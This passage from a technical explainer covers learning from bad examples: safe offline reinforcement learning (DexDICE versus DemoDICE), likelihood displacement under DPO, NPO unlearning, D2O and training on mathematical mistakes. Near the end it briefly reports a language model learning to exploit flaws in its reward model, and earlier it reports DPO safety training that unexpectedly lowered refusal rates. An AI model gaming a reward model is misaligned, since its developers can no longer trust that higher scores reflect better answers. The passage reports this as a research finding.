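The estimate is also imperfect. On 11 tasks, Seo and colleagues found that the probability of the classifier ranking a random safe example above a random other example ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Some of the overlap between the two groups may come from ordinary steps in unsafe runs, but the guarantee assumes much cleaner separation.

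### Results on 38 tasks

The main test used the 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes Safety Gymnasium tasks that involve avoiding hazards or keeping to a speed limit. In Bullet Safety Gym, robots run or circle within a safe region, and in MetaDrive a car must reach its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

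A run counted as fast if its return was above the 90th percentile of the safe runs' returns. The pool was the whole dataset for each task.

The most informative comparison is with two versions of DemoDICE that replace confinement with a penalty for departing from the safe runs. DemoDICE-S trains on records from the ten safe runs, and DemoDICE-U trains on records from the whole pool. The cost limit in the table is 1.

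| Tasks | Method | Average return | Average cost | Limit met | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | DexDICE | 0.37 | 0.71 | 17 | 9 |
| | DemoDICE-S | 0.27 | 0.68 | 18 | 4 |
| | DemoDICE-U | 0.47 | 1.84 | 10 | 5 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | DexDICE | 0.59 | 0.63 | 7 | 5 |
| | DemoDICE-S | 0.46 | 1.02 | 5 | 0 |
| | DemoDICE-U | 0.63 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| MetaDrive (9) | DexDICE | 0.50 | 0.69 | 7 | 5 |
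| | DemoDICE-S | 0.33 | 0.28 | 9 | 5 |
| | DemoDICE-U | 0.71 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |

DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. Among the methods that met the limit, it had the highest return on 19 tasks, counting near-ties. Cloning the fast runs met the limit on only five tasks. In a separate comparison, SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20 tasks.

DemoDICE-S met the limit on 32 of the 38 tasks, one more than DexDICE, and did so more often on both Safety Gymnasium and MetaDrive. DexDICE had a higher average return across all tasks, at 0.45 compared with 0.32 for DemoDICE-S. These results give little reason to prefer DexDICE if staying within the limit is all that matters.

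DemoDICE-S differs from DexDICE in its training records as well as its penalty, so DemoDICE-U is the better comparison. DemoDICE-U failed on 26 tasks with a penalty weight of 0.1, the weight that left the policy speeding half the time in the example. A stronger penalty might have made it safer. Seo and colleagues tested weights from 0.01 to 100 in a small grid world where they could calculate exact solutions. The penalised policy's return still dropped when the safe runs were slow, while the confined policy kept a high return and a low cost.

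DexDICE's performance also depends on its setting $\kappa$. With the best of six values for each task, it would have met the limit on 36 tasks. But Seo and colleagues chose those values after seeing the test results, which a user without a simulator could not do.

### Ten trials on a real robot

Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person drove it by joystick for 114 runs, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately cautious. Coming within 65 cm of an obstacle, measured from the robot's laser scanner, counted as a violation.

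| Method | Reached the goal | Time to goal | Share of steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the safe runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Cloning records inside the safe support | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |
| FISOR with estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.9% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.0% |

DexDICE was the only method that reached the goal every time, and it had no violations. It took less than half as long as the policy cloned from only the safe runs, which still came too close to obstacles.

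Ten trials in one arena can't establish reliability. A robot with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time. The difference from DemoDICE-U's eight successes could easily be due to chance. Seo and colleagues also used a stricter $\kappa$ of 0.2 here, and they didn't test DemoDICE-S on the robot.

### Too few safe runs, or too little overlap

In further tests on six simulated tasks, Seo and colleagues varied the number of safe runs from 2 to 20. DexDICE performed poorly only with 2 safe runs, which were too few to estimate the safe support reliably.

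Another experiment varied how many of 20 fast runs were also safe. DexDICE stayed safe with a high return when five of them were safe, but not when only one was. The main benchmark avoids the worst case by construction, because a tenth of the runs labelled safe on each task also count as fast.

If the safe and fast runs share no pairs, the objective has no solution. Every permitted policy uses pairs that the fast runs never contain, so its divergence from them is infinite. If the safe runs contain every possible pair, the constraint excludes no policies, and the learned policy imitates the fast runs.

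The overlap has to be in state-action pairs, not in whole runs. For example, a hurried driver may run red lights but take efficient routes, parts of which a careful driver also uses. If the rules change, the company can record new safe trips and keep the existing fast ones.

### What each approach needs from its data

ContraDICE needs a bad set that covers the dangers. If the accident data contains no tailgating, the policy isn't specifically trained to avoid it, and the only protection is that the good runs don't contain tailgating either. DexDICE confines the policy to the behaviour in its safe set, so that set has to cover the task. If ten safe trips include no motorway driving, the policy has no permitted action on the motorway.

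Missing examples are therefore more likely to make repulsion unsafe and confinement unhelpful. But if the car ends up on the motorway anyway, the Gaussian policy will still output an action, even though it has learned nothing from the safe runs about which one to take.

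## Training language models on preferred and rejected answers

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Language models learn from text of mixed quality too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but a model that perfectly imitated human writing would assert it half the time.

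Developers therefore continue training on comparisons. For each prompt, a person or another model marks one of two answers as preferred, $y^+$, and the other as rejected, $y^-$. This training often makes rejected answers less probable without making preferred answers more probable, although one would expect it to do both.

### A loss on the gap between two answers

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first learns a reward $r(x,y)$ from the comparisons and then looks for the policy that solves

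$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The solution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, solves this formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

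$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and is too expensive to compute. But the usual preference model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

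Writing $\hat r$ for $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-)-\hat r(y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) combines a cloning step on the preferred answer with a reversed cloning step on the rejected one. Both steps are scaled by a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without this weight.

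The weight shrinks slowly, though. With $\beta=0.1$, it is still 0.12 after the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of 500 million. That change is small for a long answer, since making every token in a 200-token answer 10% less probable makes the whole answer 1.4 billion times less probable.

The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the only training pair prefers "No" to "Never". The table shows two possible results of training, with $\beta=1$.

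| Answer | Before training | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Yes (in neither role) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In both outcomes, "No" has become about 2.7 times more probable relative to "Never", so the loss has fallen by the same amount. But in the second, both answers have become less probable, and the model now usually answers "Yes". A second pair that preferred "No" to "Yes" would distinguish the two outcomes. Real datasets usually compare two of an enormous number of possible answers, so they provide very little information about the rest.

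### How a preferred answer loses probability

If every answer had its own adjustable score, the second outcome could not happen. A DPO step would raise the score of "No", lower the score of "Never" and leave the score of "Yes" unchanged, so the probability of "No" would always rise. In a real model, however, the answers share parameters. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and a token's score is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector.

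The problem can occur even in one dimension. Suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures negation: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Raising the score of "No" relative to "Never" by changing $h$ then requires lowering $h$. If $h$ falls by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. Starting from the probabilities in the table, this gives exactly the second outcome, because lowering $h$ shifts probability toward less negative answers.

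In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Earlier work had attributed the fall to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule out these causes, Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

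| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

The last drop in probability is the steepest, but it is harmless because the probability moved to the same word capitalized differently or with a space in front. Words with the opposite meaning gained probability when the preferred and rejected answers were similar.

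For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the preferred and the rejected answer. The score, which they call CHES, is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, though in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict these drops.

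### Safety training that reduced refusals

The more worrying experiment used two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from the model and labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO, solely to make it refuse more often.

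The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama on the training prompts, and it fell similarly on new prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal had the same effect.

Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, the rate fell again. Training on refusals from other sources, which human raters had labelled, also avoided the fall. The problem therefore came from the pairs, not from DPO's loss alone.

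### Does the preferred answer have to gain?

Some decline follows from the usual order of training. Developers often clone the preferred answers first and use the result as the reference model. If that model already reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, their average log-probability changes during DPO by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;0.$$

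If a model is first trained to clone the preferred answers, and this maximizes their average probability, any later change must lower it. *From r to Q* (2024) makes this argument and finds that, without the cloning stage, the probability of the preferred answers stays above its starting level. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement, a fall in that probability, in models that had skipped the cloning stage. The argument also doesn't explain why a model trained to prefer "No" should shift to "Yes".

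A fall in the preferred answer's probability can even be welcome if that answer is only the better of two poor ones, since cloning it would teach the model to give poor answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that training on such pairs can still improve a model, because the model can learn from what makes one answer better than the other.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because few answers are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

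### Attempts to hold the level up

The most direct fix is to add a cloning term to the loss, $-\lambda\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$, which grows as the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment, this stopped the decline in the preferred answer's probability, but filtering increased refusals more.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and trains on them in order of difficulty. On Llama-3-8B with general feedback data, it outperformed both DPO with a cloning term and DPOP, another loss with an added term. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports earlier evidence that models learn reasoning much better from near-miss errors than from random ones. The pairs that cause the most displacement may therefore also be some of the most informative. Whether to filter them out probably depends on the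 task, since a pair of two refusals contains little information about when to refuse.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) instead multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the loss in the "No" and "Never" example is 0.46 for the first outcome, in which "No" gains, and 0.64 for the second, so training now favours the first. However, a factor below 1 also weakens the push against the rejected answer.

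*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It proves that an f-divergence can resist displacement only if $f(t)$ reaches its minimum at $t \ge 1$, though meeting this condition does not guarantee resistance. The usual form of the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, does not meet it because its minimum is at $t \approx 0.37$. The replacement loss reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

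*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall in the probability of preferred answers to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. Its regularisation term kept the preferred answers at about the same probability throughout DPO training.

### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of a bad answer raises the total probability of the others. Suppose four answers have independent scores, so that similarity plays no role, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of one answer. The step lowers that answer's score and raises the score of each other answer by its own current probability.

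| Answer | Before | After a step against A | After a step against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If the model's most probable answer is wrong, training against it raises the probability of the second most probable answer the most. If the rejected answer was already rare, training against it frees almost no probability, yet the most probable answer gains 8 percentage points at the expense of answers B and C. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the rejected answer becomes rarer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore trains less strongly against answers that are already very improbable.

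So training on bad answers alone can make good answers more probable, but only if the model already ranks them highly.

### Forgetting without collapse

Bad examples alone can be used for unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of certain training texts, such as private information, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of those texts where cloning would raise it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that this soon makes the model produce gibberish. The loss has no lower limit, and the gradient stays large even after the model has forgotten the texts.

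Their method, NPO, is DPO with the preferred answer left out:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by $2\pi^\beta/(\pi^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. This weight starts at 1 and, for $\beta=1$, drops to 0.18 once the text is ten times less probable than under the reference model. In a simple classification problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters drift from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO, so the drift slows without stopping.

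They tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The model first learned all the authors and then had to forget some. A method succeeded if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors (a p-value above 0.05). When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO succeeded. At 10%, only NPO with an extra cloning term on the remaining data succeeded while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

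Increasing the cloning term's weight from 0 to 2 improved the forgetting as well as protecting other knowledge, although a weight of 5 made the forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloning preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the facts. They relied more on the good data when more of the data was bad, raising the weight to 5 to make the model forget half of the authors and to 12 for 90%.

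Later work looked at what replaces the forgotten answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that under NPO much of the probability moves to paraphrases, so the model stops repeating the exact text but still reveals its content. *ReLearn* (2025) reports that the next most likely token often replaces the forgotten one and can also be sensitive. If the model had only one likely token, the probability spreads over random tokens instead.

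### Rejected answers against the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, use rejected answers because they distrust the preferred ones. In the safety data they examined, many preferred answers were themselves harmful, and people can recognise a bad answer more reliably than a good one. Their method, D2O, replaces the preferred answer with $K$ answers $y_i$ that the model generates itself:

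$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Averaging over 11 answers limits the damage from any harmful one. Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts. Separate reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 compared the answers after training with those of the original Alpaca. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse.

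| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| D2O without its own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D2O, own answers without added instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

D2O reduced harmfulness far more than the alternatives and made the model slightly less helpful. But the bad examples alone don't seem to explain the improvement. The model normally received extra instructions, including moral ones, when generating its own answers. Without them (fifth row), harmfulness barely improved. So although the human labels were all negative, the method also needed a supply of better answers. Ordinary DPO on the same rejected and self-generated answers reached a harmfulness of −2.97,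 so the averaging also contributed.

### Learning mathematics from mistakes

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of good answers becoming more likely without direct reinforcement. A model attempted each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times, and a program checked the final answers. Right attempts got a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on only the right attempts and another on only the wrong ones. They compared these with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use both right and wrong attempts.

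The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The columns give the percentage of problems solved either in one attempt or in at least one of 256 attempts, on the MATH test set and the harder AIME 2025 competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
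| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right attempts weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The one-attempt score is the average probability of a correct answer, so it directly measures whether training made correct answers more likely. Training on mistakes alone raised it from 63.2% to 75.7% on MATH. Training on correct attempts gave a similar gain but made the answers less varied, so the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it did before training. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since 6.6 points is two of the competition's 30 problems.

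Much of this is due to the starting model, which already solved 63% of the MATH problems at the first attempt and nearly all of them within 256 attempts. Probability taken from a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of moving to a right one. Zhu and colleagues agree that the method refines existing knowledge rather than adding new behaviour. They tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics.

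Here the model generates the mistakes during training, so its most probable errors appear most often, which is the favourable case in the four-answer example. Training on a fixed dataset, by contrast, can keep lowering an answer's probability long after that answer has become rare in the model's output.

Reinforcement learning doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that under GRPO, the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes the problem to wrong answers that the model already assigns low probability and wrong answers that resemble correct ones. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training only on wrong answers. Adding correct answers at a tenth of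 the weight prevented this decline.

### Why negative feedback needs a reference

DPO needs both answers for each prompt. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive an objective that works with either kind:

$$\max_\pi\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

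The derivation starts from a target policy, which is the reference model restricted to its acceptable answers. With accepted examples, the learner can clone that policy directly and needs no penalty. With only rejected examples, it has to recover the policy by subtracting the distribution of rejected answers from the reference model's distribution, much as SafeDICE subtracts bad data from a mixed pool. Cloning the target then means raising the log-probability of the reference model's answers and lowering that of the rejected ones. The first part is the KL penalty, up to a constant, and its correct weight relative to the second is $\beta=1/b$, where $b$ is the share of the reference model's answers that are bad.

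The penalty is therefore the part of the objective that specifies what to do instead. Without it, the objective has no limit, as in gradient ascent. The correct weight is also always greater than 1, which limits repulsion much as ContraDICE does.

Using the clone of the pool from the three-action example as the reference model, with 95% bad data, gives these solutions for rejected examples alone:

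| β | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| 1/0.95, about 1.053 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The correct weight recovers the good policy exactly, but with a slightly smaller weight there is no solution, and a slightly larger one keeps much of the bad behaviour. If half the answers are bad, the correct weight is 2, and errors in the weight matter much less.

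Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the expected pattern on simulated control tasks. In each state they ranked four actions with a learned value function, accepted the top two and rejected the others. Learning from rejected actions alone required a $\beta$ above 1 and could collapse without a penalty, while learning from accepted actions worked at any value tested. They conclude that the exact value of $\beta$ hardly matters once it is large enough. This is plausible for these tests because the researchers regularly replaced the reference model with the improved policy, so improvements could add up even though a large $\beta$ made each one smaller.

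They also trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt and a reward model to rank them. Training on accepted answers alone, rejected answers alone, or both raised the reward, and using both raised it fastest. Using both also led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model soonest, after which GPT-4 preferred its answers less often.

The last experiment was offline and used a fixed set of 140,000 recorded attempts by a robot to stack objects. Many of the attempts were bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues labelled the steps in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected, and trained the policy to imitate all 140,000 so that it would stay close to the data.

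| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 24 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Cloning everything, plus accepted steps | 26 |
| Cloning everything, minus rejected steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Rejected steps helped far more than accepted ones, because they cancelled the bad behaviour that cloning had copied. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The labels came from a value function trained on the rewards of all 140,000 attempts, so a learner without rewards would need another source of labels.
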